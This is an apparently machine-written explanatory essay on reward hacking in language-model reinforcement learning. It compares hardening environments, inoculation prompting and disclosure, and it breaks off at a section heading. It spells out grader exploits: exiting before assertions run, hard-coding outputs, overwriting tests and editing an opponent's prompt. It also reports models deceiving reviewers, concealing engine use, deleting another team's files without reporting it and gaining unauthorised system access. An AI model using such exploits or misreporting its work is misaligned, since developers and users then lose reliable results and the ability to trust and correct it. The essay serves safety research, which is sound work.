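# Reward hacking that cannot be fully prevented: hardening environments, controlling what hacks teach, and eliciting disclosure compared

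## How training comes to reward cheating

Reward hacking means getting high reward in training without doing the task as its designers intended. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a method that scores a program's attempts at a task and adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, stands in for what the designers want. Where the two differ, training favours the behaviour that scores higher, even if the designers didn't want it.

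In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the usual example of reward hacking, an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

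Language models now get a lot of this kind of training. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers set it tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. An RL environment consists of the task, the tools the model may use and the program that scores the result, called the grader. Automatic graders can score far more attempts than people could read, but they also have flaws that let models cheat. Developers have not managed to fix all of these flaws, so they need a policy for the cheating that gets through.

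### One task and eight attempts

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that takes the arrival and departure times of trains and returns the smallest number of platforms a station needs. The grader runs the model's code with a file of assertions, each of which checks the function's answer for one timetable. It then checks the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it stops. Zero conventionally means no error, and a failed assertion produces a nonzero exit code.

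A submission can open with a line that makes Python exit immediately with code zero. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) explains that the process then ends before any assertion runs, so the grader records a pass for a program that never did the task. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left this hole and two others in their coding environments to study what models learn from using them.

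After the grade comes the update. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward counts only by comparison with the rest of the group. What an attempt earns is its advantage, for which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

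Suppose the model tries the platform task eight times. Seven attempts are honest but wrong, perhaps because they mishandle a train that arrives just as another leaves. The eighth is a hack that exits early. The rewards are seven zeros and a single 1, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The hack's advantage is (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, about +2.65, and each honest failure's is (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, about −0.38. A variant of the algorithm leaves out the division, which gives smaller advantages with the same signs, +0.875 and −0.125.

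Other groups of eight come out differently:

| Eight attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass, hack or honest | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 7 honest failures | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 hack, 1 correct, 6 failures | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 hack, 5 correct, 2 failures | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1 hack, 7 correct | 1 | 0 | no update | none in the group |
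| 8 honest failures | 0 | 0 | none in the group | no update |

Training always pushes the hack and the correct solution up equally, because the grader gave them the same reward. A false pass also changes how training treats the other attempts, a weakness of group-relative training that *STAR-GRPO* (2026) sets out to repair. Had the eighth attempt failed like the rest, the honest failures would have received no push. Because it hacked, training pushes all seven down, including one that may have needed only a single comparison sign changed to be correct. A lone correct solution gets a push of +2.65, which falls to +1.73 when a hack also passes.

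### Why hard tasks favour hacks

GRPO reinforces a passing attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group pass. If a fraction p of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 2.65 when one attempt in eight passes and 0.58 when six do. On an easy task, where most attempts pass, a hack gets only a small advantage, and correct solutions get the same one. On a task with no honest solution, only hacks can pass. A group of eight failures has no spread in reward and produces no update (Golechha and colleagues skipped such groups outright), so every update on that task is toward a hack.

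The hack does not have to be common at the start of training. A model that exits early in one attempt out of a hundred will do so at least once in about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts. At one attempt in ten, the figure is 57 percent. But training cannot reward a hack the model never tries, so many experiments describe the available hacks in the prompt. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens after a model finds a hack than of how soon it would find one.

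A task becomes unsolvable by accident when someone writes a wrong test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using model-based judges to examine groups of attempts with no successes and determine whether the task was truly hard, underspecified or broken. Researchers also build unsolvable tasks deliberately. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks, alters one expected value in the tests or adds an assertion that contradicts another, so no correct program can pass and any pass must be a hack. Some of its tests also had unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark in an experiment, excluded 54 of 348 tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of the other from the software-repository part because the altered test files failed to compile or broke in similar ways.

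In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on tasks of this kind. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect, and ran GRPO with instructions that hinted at the hacks. The model could exit before the assertions or hard-code the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to hack, the hacking rate was close to 100 percent by the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps. Problems that are hard but solvable have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems, filtered so that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them.

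Finished models also try hacks more often when a task is hard. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted a hidden answer file and a bug in three puzzle games, then made the games progressively harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most of the five models and most games, the hack rate rose with each level of difficulty, though the individual rates are rough because each setting had only ten games. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports a possible internal counterpart in a Qwen model. An activation pattern associated with a task going badly grew stronger before the hack, and it diverged between runs that ended in hacking and other runs about five turns ahead. If this holds, a hard task increases both the chance that a hack appears in the group and the credit the hack receives in the update.

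### What the rising reward hides

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked this process through a whole training run. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three holes, including early exit, and scored it separately on a complete set that was not used in training. Success on the complete tests rose to 49 percent around step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while success on the flawed tests rose to 86 percent. The model's written reasoning also changed. On one sorting task, it began by sorting. By step 40 it was submitting an object that compares as equal to anything, apparently in good faith. By step 140 it wrote that this did not solve the problem and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

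Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this turn happens. They divide attempts into correct ones, hacks, and those the grader rejects, and assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected attempts more likely, and let q be the share of hacks among the passes. Under idealised training, in which the model follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows if and only if

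(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, because more of the push goes to hacks when more of the passes are hacks. Any protection must therefore come from the first term. That term is negative when the changes that make the model better at the task raise the likelihood of correct answers more than that of hacks, and positive when they raise the likelihood of hacks more. In a simple simulation, the share of passes that were hacked at the start determined the outcome. Correctness improved throughout when that share was 10 percent, improved and then fell when it was 30 percent, and fell from the beginning when it was 50 percent.

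They then trained a small language model with GRPO on a digit-replacement task whose grader checked only the last two digits. After training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The setup favoured hacking, since the prompt offered a wrong answer to copy and the model had already practised hacking before the run. The accompanying proof does not depend on these conditions. Because the grader scores a hack and a correct answer alike, the complete training record (every prompt, attempt, reward and gradient) looks the same whether all the passes are correct or some are hacks. No monitor using that record alone can tell the difference, and no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. Information about correctness therefore has to come from outside the record. When Moya and colleagues checked the true correctness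 of a randomly chosen quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the updates accordingly, 95.2 percent of answers were correct.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Exit codes are one weakness in one kind of grader. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked more generally when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward that only approximates the true one. They define two rewards as hackable relative to a set of policies (rules for acting) if the set contains a pair that the rewards rank in opposite orders. In the platform task, "always exit early" scores 1 on the flawed grader and 0 on true correctness, while "solve it honestly three times in ten" scores 0.3 on both. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the flawed grader is hackable.

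Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that also rewards cleaning the bedroom is not hackable as long as the robot doesn't act randomly. It doesn't reward cleaning the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. If the robot can act randomly, this proxy becomes hackable too. It gives 0.5 to a policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and 0 to a policy that always cleans just the kitchen, although their true values are 0.5 and 1.

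Skalse and colleagues proved that the coin-toss result holds more generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where reward depends only on the current step. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a set with some volume, where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Over such a set of policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also have volume. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies'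 visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line.

The discouraging half of the result does not necessarily apply to a language model, even though the model picks its words by chance. There are vastly more possible texts than parameters, so the policies one network can realise form a set with no volume in the space of all policies, and Skalse and colleagues show by example that the result holds for some such sets and not others. Even where the theorem does apply, it proves only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It doesn't identify the pair, measure the loss, or show whether training would ever reach it. The definition of hackability also counts inversions that hardly matter, such as one involving a policy with high true value and low proxy reward that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues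 themselves write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." The theorem is a good reason to doubt that a grader is safe just because someone has patched its known holes, but the claim that developers cannot fully prevent hacking in practice has to rest on what they find in real environments.

### Where honest work ends

The hacks described so far are easy to recognise, since nobody who asks for a platform counter wants a program that quits. Cassidy Laidlaw, who has proposed a rival formal definition of reward hacking, began a talk on the definition with the boat race and the remark that "you kind of know it when you see it" (Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*). Hacks are harder to recognise when the tests contradict the written instructions, because a program that satisfies the tests may be cheating or may be following the better evidence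 of what the user wants. For this reason, the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt tells the model to flag such contradictions.

The term "reward hacking" has two meanings, as the March 2026 post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out. It can mean that a flawed reward reinforced behaviour the developers did not want, or that a model cheats on a task it was given in words. A model can learn flattery from a flawed reward without cheating at any stated task. It can also cheat at stated tasks for other reasons, for instance because sound training taught it to persist at all costs. Repairing environments would do nothing about cheating that does not come from a flawed reward.

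A chess experiment from November 2026 shows that the wording of a task can change whether a model uses outside help. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's model Astra was told that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file defining them as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the file, did not use the engine in any of 5 games, and lost them all.

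With only five games, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent. Follow-up tests gave similar results, though. Hoang tried 41 wordings and gave the five most promising ten fresh games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten, and three of the four linked definitions cut it to none. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one, and that the original test could not distinguish between the two. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that this is little comfort because users need to know in advance that the model will do what they intend, and cannot try every phrasing to see which one works.

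Hoang's objection weakens the charge of deliberate cheating, although Astra's silence about the engine is hard to reconcile with an innocent explanation. Other chess cases are more clearly deliberate. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine, and some models replaced the opponent with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. The training update doesn't depend on whether the model meant to cheat. If Hoang's games had been training, each win with the engine would have earned a reward of 1, whatever the model took the rules to be. But the model's understanding of the rules may matter a good deal for what it learns from that reward.

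### What the update leaves behind

The arithmetic determines which attempts become more likely, but not what the model learns from them. A model that earned +2.65 for exiting early might learn only that trick, or a general tendency to look for holes in any test. It might also become a reward seeker, which researchers at OpenAI define as a model that represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal.

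The most worrying possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. Golechha and colleagues report that Anthropic found this in models that learned to hack in its production coding environments, which then misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. Jose and Stastny found that models that learned to hack in their environment misbehaved more in tests that gave them a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or to frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Models trained on a repaired version of the environment did not show this increase. Golechha and colleagues, using different open models, produced hacking reliably but broad misalignment only in some runs and on some tests. Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends and what it depends on.

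A developer can keep a hack from earning reward, change what the reward teaches, or train the model to report the hack. The first approach requires repairing the grader or catching the hack. The Beam developers ran the tests in a separate environment that the submitted code could not change, and gave zero to any pass that a judge classed as a hack. In the group of eight above, that turns the only 1 into a 0 and cancels the update. Anthropic went further and paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its training data was teaching, according to the September 2026 commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. In the second approach, the hack keeps its +2.65, but the developer changes what the model learns from it. One example is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is allowed and drops that text in use. In the third approach, the developer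 trains the model to admit hacks, for example in a confession, a separate statement after the answer that is rewarded only for honesty.

These approaches differ in whether and where they get the information that Moya and colleagues proved the grader's own record cannot supply. Hardening must get it from better tests, judges and audits. Inoculation prompting doesn't need it, because the same text goes into every attempt, hacked or honest. Disclosure tries to get it from the model. The model in the sorting example had it, since by step 140 it could state that its answer was wrong and that the tests would pass it.

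## The case for hardening the environments

Hardening means finding and fixing flaws in environments so that hacks fail, or catching hacks before they earn reward. If early exits score 0, for example, training doesn't reinforce them, and the model doesn't learn whatever else a rewarded hack might have taught it. NIST, the US standards agency, considers this a basic task for developers, who must design training tasks carefully so that models don't converge on unintended solutions that score well.

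In group-relative training, a failed hack produces no update if every other attempt in its group also fails. If another attempt is correct, training makes the hack less likely, as it does any other wrong answer. Repairing an environment so that a hack fails therefore discourages the hack a little whenever the model can also do the task.

Fixing flawed tests also protects the model's capability. In the run that Beigi and colleagues followed, the flawed tests eventually made the model a worse programmer, so even a developer who didn't care about its honesty would have wanted to fix them. Changing what a hack teaches, or getting the model to admit it, does not by itself solve this problem, because the flawed grader keeps rewarding incorrect programs.

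The slogan applies only to training updates. A model can also pick up a hack from what it reads while working. Vaid (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 preregistered experiments on agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The experiments didn't change the models' parameters, so they don't contradict the slogan. But they matter if agents share a workspace during training, because a failed hack left in view prompts more attempts, and the grader may miss one of them.

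### Checking a task before and during training

A developer first needs to know that a task is solvable, because training on a task with no honest solution can only reinforce hacks. A simple check is to confirm that the grader passes a known correct solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that allow cheating, and those that no model can pass without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The company's guidance asks outside organisations that evaluate its models to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. Agents that find a target offline or a task impossible often look for other ways to finish.

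A grader that passes a correct solution may also pass wrong ones. Developers look for such errors by attacking their own graders, which is called red-teaming. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this for benchmarks, which have the same parts as an RL environment but are used to compare models. They sorted past hacks into eight recurring kinds of flaw, wrote a checklist for designers, and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search a benchmark for ways to score without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. In four of them, the share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent after the audit.

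Anthropic recommends something similar for sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which agents work. The model that is due to be tested checks the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to break out, without internet access and under close human supervision. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. It also makes sense to have a model attack its grader before training, since it is likely to find the holes it would otherwise find during training. But the model gets better at finding holes as it trains, so a grader it can't exploit at the start of a run may be exploitable by the end.

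So review has to continue during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A monitor is a classifier or model that reads attempts and flags suspected hacks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods with human review on programming problems where an agent could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. The methods were hidden tests that the agent never saw, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective on unambiguous hacks, while the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests can still be worth including in the grader, because they make a hard-coded answer fail even if no one notices it.

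A flag means only that an environment may have a flaw, so a person has to decide whether it does, and if so, someone has to repair it. The repaired version should then go through the whole review again before another run uses it, because a patch can introduce a new flaw or make the honest solution fail. Anthropic made this recertification mandatory in the spring of 2026, after its earlier review process had fallen behind.

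### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic published its account on 31 August 2026, a month after it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The account covers most of the practice described above, including what went wrong.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that didn't. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again, and resumed training.

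Repairing the environments without rolling the model back to an earlier checkpoint would have stopped rewarding the habit but left it in the model, and by then it had spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Rolling back removes the habit, but only if someone notices it in time and a checkpoint exists from before it developed. Anthropic had not always noticed in time, and did not detect an earlier model's tendency to hack, that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. It then expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training runs.

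By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to adjudicate each one that was flagged. Hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than staff could filter and fix them. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Several misconfigurations in the software that ran the environments had caused the mistake, and tracing them revealed other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

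In April the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software to make every environment and reward follow an agreed specification, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The review flagged over 10 percent of the environments in the production mix for problems including hackable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The company reinstated these environments only after repairing them.

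Monitors still missed some flaws. They correctly flagged others, but in some cases a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive, which left the flawed environment in training longer. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for pre-release models for several weeks and added a classifier to catch attempts to probe or escape them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most of the training has since resumed, but some environments are still waiting for manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

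That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also described work to secure the company's research environments and monitor chains of thought more widely. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more serious incidents, and that gaps in it contributed to the ones that happened. That caution seems right, because the account has no comparison with the same model trained on the environments from before the freeze. The February rollback also did not produce a model that never cheats. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, including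 Mythos Preview at 7.8 percent. Mythos Preview's rate might have been higher without the rollback, or the same.

### Can review keep up?

Critics of relying on hardening can draw most of their case from Anthropic's own account. The company had been improving its monitoring for several generations of models but still did not keep up with the environments it was producing, and when it checked them, more than one in ten had a problem. The critics also expect the flaws to get harder to see, because a stronger model can find holes that the environments' designers, and perhaps their reviewers, would miss.

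The November 2026 blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes subtler hacks. On a programming task with known flaws, in which the grader measured the work done by one function, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside that function and tuned its code to the examples in the evaluation. Both hacks are less blatant than exiting before the tests run, and a reviewer could take either for clever engineering. On another set of tasks, peralice skimmed attempts that an automated judge had marked as cheating and at first thought the judge was wrong, because the model's description of its work sounded honest. But the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. Peralice's mistake looks like the one Anthropic's reviewers made, and a persuasive model makes it easier to make.

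In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed. Its monitor flags 90 of the flawed environments and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of all flags are then false, so reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss one real flag in five, 18 flawed environments go back into training, along with the 10 the monitor missed. If the monitor flagged only 2% of the sound environments instead of 10%, five flags in six would be correct, and reviewers would have much less reason to expect a false alarm. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags, and it expects that working more closely with the people who build the environments will make its monitors more precise.

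Defenders' simplest reply is that a developer decides how fast it makes environments, so it can make fewer if review is the bottleneck. The April freeze in effect did this. Review can also speed up, since the models that find subtler holes in training can look for the same holes in an audit, as BenchJack's coding agents did.

Hacks also become easier to find as training makes them more common, which is when they do most of their damage. If a hack accounts for 5 percent of the passing attempts in an environment, a reviewer who reads 60 randomly chosen passes has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it accounts for half of them, reading five gives a chance of about 97 percent. These odds hold only if the reviewer recognises the hack on sight, so this kind of review helps far more with crude hacks than with the kind that peralice found.

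By the time a hack is common enough to find this way, the model has already learned it. Some defenders therefore propose rolling back training routinely. Throughout the run, the developer tracks a measure of reward hacking based on the model's internal activity. When the measure starts to rise, the developer halts training and looks up which environments supplied the batches where it rose. The suspicious ones are those where the model had been stuck and now does very well, and its attempts there reveal the trick. The developer repairs these environments and any others with the same hole, builds a classifier for the trick, and checks what else the model has suddenly learned to solve. Training then restarts from a checkpoint before the rise, and the cycle repeats whenever the measure rises again.

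This could end with a model that hacks in ways the measure can't detect. According to the proposal, that could happen only by chance, because the reward never depends on the measure and so no update pushes the model to fool it. Even without that push, a hack that the measure misses keeps its full reward through every restart, while the developer removes the hacks that the measure detects. After many cycles, the remaining hacks would tend to be undetectable ones, even though nothing trained the model to hide them. The proposal also needs an accurate internal measure. Anthropic's February rollback did not need one, because its staff caught the behaviour by reading what the model wrote.

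None of these replies shows that every flaw in a set of environments can be removed, but hardening doesn't have to be perfect if the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of rewarded hacks. In that case, fixing 90 flaws out of 100 removes most of the harm. If a few rewarded hacks can teach a model a general lesson, the same repairs help much less. Jose and Stastny's model learned to hack very quickly, but every task in its environment was hackable, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in a production mix where only a few percent of tasks are.

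### Hacks that a program can verify

Much of the difficulty in review comes from having to judge whether an attempt was a hack. Roth and colleagues avoid the judgement by planting the hacks themselves. They put a wrapper around an existing environment, a layer of software through which every action passes. For each planted hack h, the wrapper computes

h(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise

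The check is an ordinary program, so it takes almost no compute to run and gives the same result every time. It leaves the original environment and its reward unchanged.

They applied this to TextArena, a collection of text-based games. The wrapper gives the model a mock file system with commands for listing, reading, moving, writing, encrypting and decrypting files. Some of the files are harmless, and others contain one of four hacks:

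| Planted hack | What the program flags | Games | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading the file that holds the answer | 13 | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting the bug | 5 | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions, readable | Reading the opponent's prompt | 8 | 17.5% |
| Opponent's instructions, editable | Inserting text into what the opponent sees | 8 | 3.8% |

The rates are averages over 12 models, each of which played five series of three games in every environment. A series counts as hacked if the model used a planted hack at least once. The models hacked in 17.2 percent of series, with GPT-5.4 lowest at 8.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast highest at 28.5 percent. How often a model used one kind of hack poorly predicted how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited the bugs in 28 percent of series. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited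 bugs in only 8 percent but tampered with its opponent's instructions in 31.4 percent, far more often than any other model. Fixing the kind of flaw that one model exploits most may therefore do little to stop another model from hacking.

Two further experiments by Roth and colleagues are relevant to how much a developer can leave unrepaired. In the first, adding a rule against hacking to the prompt, which takes less work than fixing the environment, lowered the hack rate in all five models tested, but not to zero. In the second, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. In a long task, a single flaw in the environment can therefore affect everything the model does after exploiting it.

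The check is exact, but it flags any reading of the hidden file, whether the model was looking for an answer or just looking around. It also detects only planted hacks, while the flaws that trouble a production team are the ones nobody knows about. Roth and colleagues built their environments to measure hacking in finished models and did not train on them. A developer could still plant a few hacks in a training run and track how often the model uses them. A rise would be a clear sign that the model had started to look for shortcuts, and might help the developer decide when to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. Giving those attempts zero reward is riskier, because the model might learn to recognise planted hacks and avoid only those.

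### What falling cheating rates can show

If hardening works, newer models from companies that harden their environments should cheat less, and recent figures appear to fit that prediction. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, 6 December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports, for each of 20 models, the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

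Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This definition of cheating is broader than fooling a grader in training, and it covers some behavior that is closer to carelessness.

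OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1 percent, and models from these two companies had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent and the four open-weight models from 16.6 to 44.1 percent, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order among the best models means little, but the gap of more than 40 points between the top and bottom is not noise. Anthropic's rate also appears to have fallen over time, since the earlier Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1 percent.

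We can't attribute these figures to hardening, because Gray Swan tests finished models and does not examine how their developers trained them. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic could have repaired environments, changed its other training, or both. Anthropic itself names another possible cause, since it found that environments designed to train alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has the same limitation. It tested an earlier set of 13 models and found that they exploited shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that scores the work, at rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. The rates varied with the style of training the models had received after pretraining, but that style includes much besides the quality of the graders.

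The low rates may also overstate how honest the models are outside tests. On a task where Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and cheating fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. These were quick experiments, and peralice calls them very tentative. But peralice's overall impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, even though it cheated only about a third as often on a benchmark made up largely of planted temptations. Cotra has a related concern that outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from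 training on them directly but doesn't stop a model from working out that it is in a test.

To attribute an improvement to hardening, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once on the original environments and once on the repaired ones. The closest experiments compare extremes. Jose and Stastny found less misbehaviour after training on a repaired environment than on a hackable one, and Anthropic found more severe misbehaviour in a model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments than in its production models. Both comparisons support the view that flawed environments do harm, but neither measures the benefit of a review like Anthropic's, which removes many but not all of the flaws from a large and changing set of environments.

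## The case for controlling what a model learns from its hacks

No review of training environments catches every flaw, so some hacks will earn reward. The developer may still be able to control whether the model learns a single trick from those hacks or a habit of looking for flaws to exploit. That habit could lead it to cheat on tasks unrelated to its training.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed the broader habit in *Countdown-Code*. In their environment, the model solves an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test, and it can cheat by changing either. After training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overwrote the test in 96 percent of attempts. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, hacks rose from 3 to 38 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. There the model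 hard-coded expected outputs instead of overwriting the test, so it had learned more than one way to cheat.

Fewer than 200 hacks were enough to start this. Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues had trained the model on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which were hacks. A developer who removes most of the flaws therefore may not remove most of the harm. This doesn't count against hardening itself, though, because when the researchers deleted the hacked examples beforehand, the same model's hacking in the environment stayed near zero.

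In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) argue that better oversight can be very expensive and may become more so as models approach superhuman ability. They propose changing the instructions to match the grader. If the grader rewards hacks, the developer asks the model for hacks during training and returns to ordinary instructions afterwards.

### Inoculation prompting in practice

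For the station-platform task, the two prompts might look like this:

| Stage | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Training | Write a function that returns the smallest number of platforms the station needs. The tests may have holes, and you are welcome to use them. |
| Use | Write a function that returns the smallest number of platforms the station needs. |

During training, the model makes its attempts with the longer prompt. If only one attempt exits early, it still gets an advantage of +2.65, but the update makes early exits more likely after a prompt that invites them, and that invitation is removed when the model is used. If the method works, most of the hacking disappears with the invitation, while the model keeps the programming skill it learned from the correct attempts.

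Since the developer doesn't have to identify the hacks, the method could in principle protect against ones that no monitor would catch.

Jose and Stastny used a longer prompt in their coding environment. They told the model that it was in training, that some environments might have flaws, and what a hack such as an early exit looks like. They also told it that the run was partly meant to find such flaws and that hacking was helpful, aligned behaviour in this case, and they included the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity." *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

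### The first experiments

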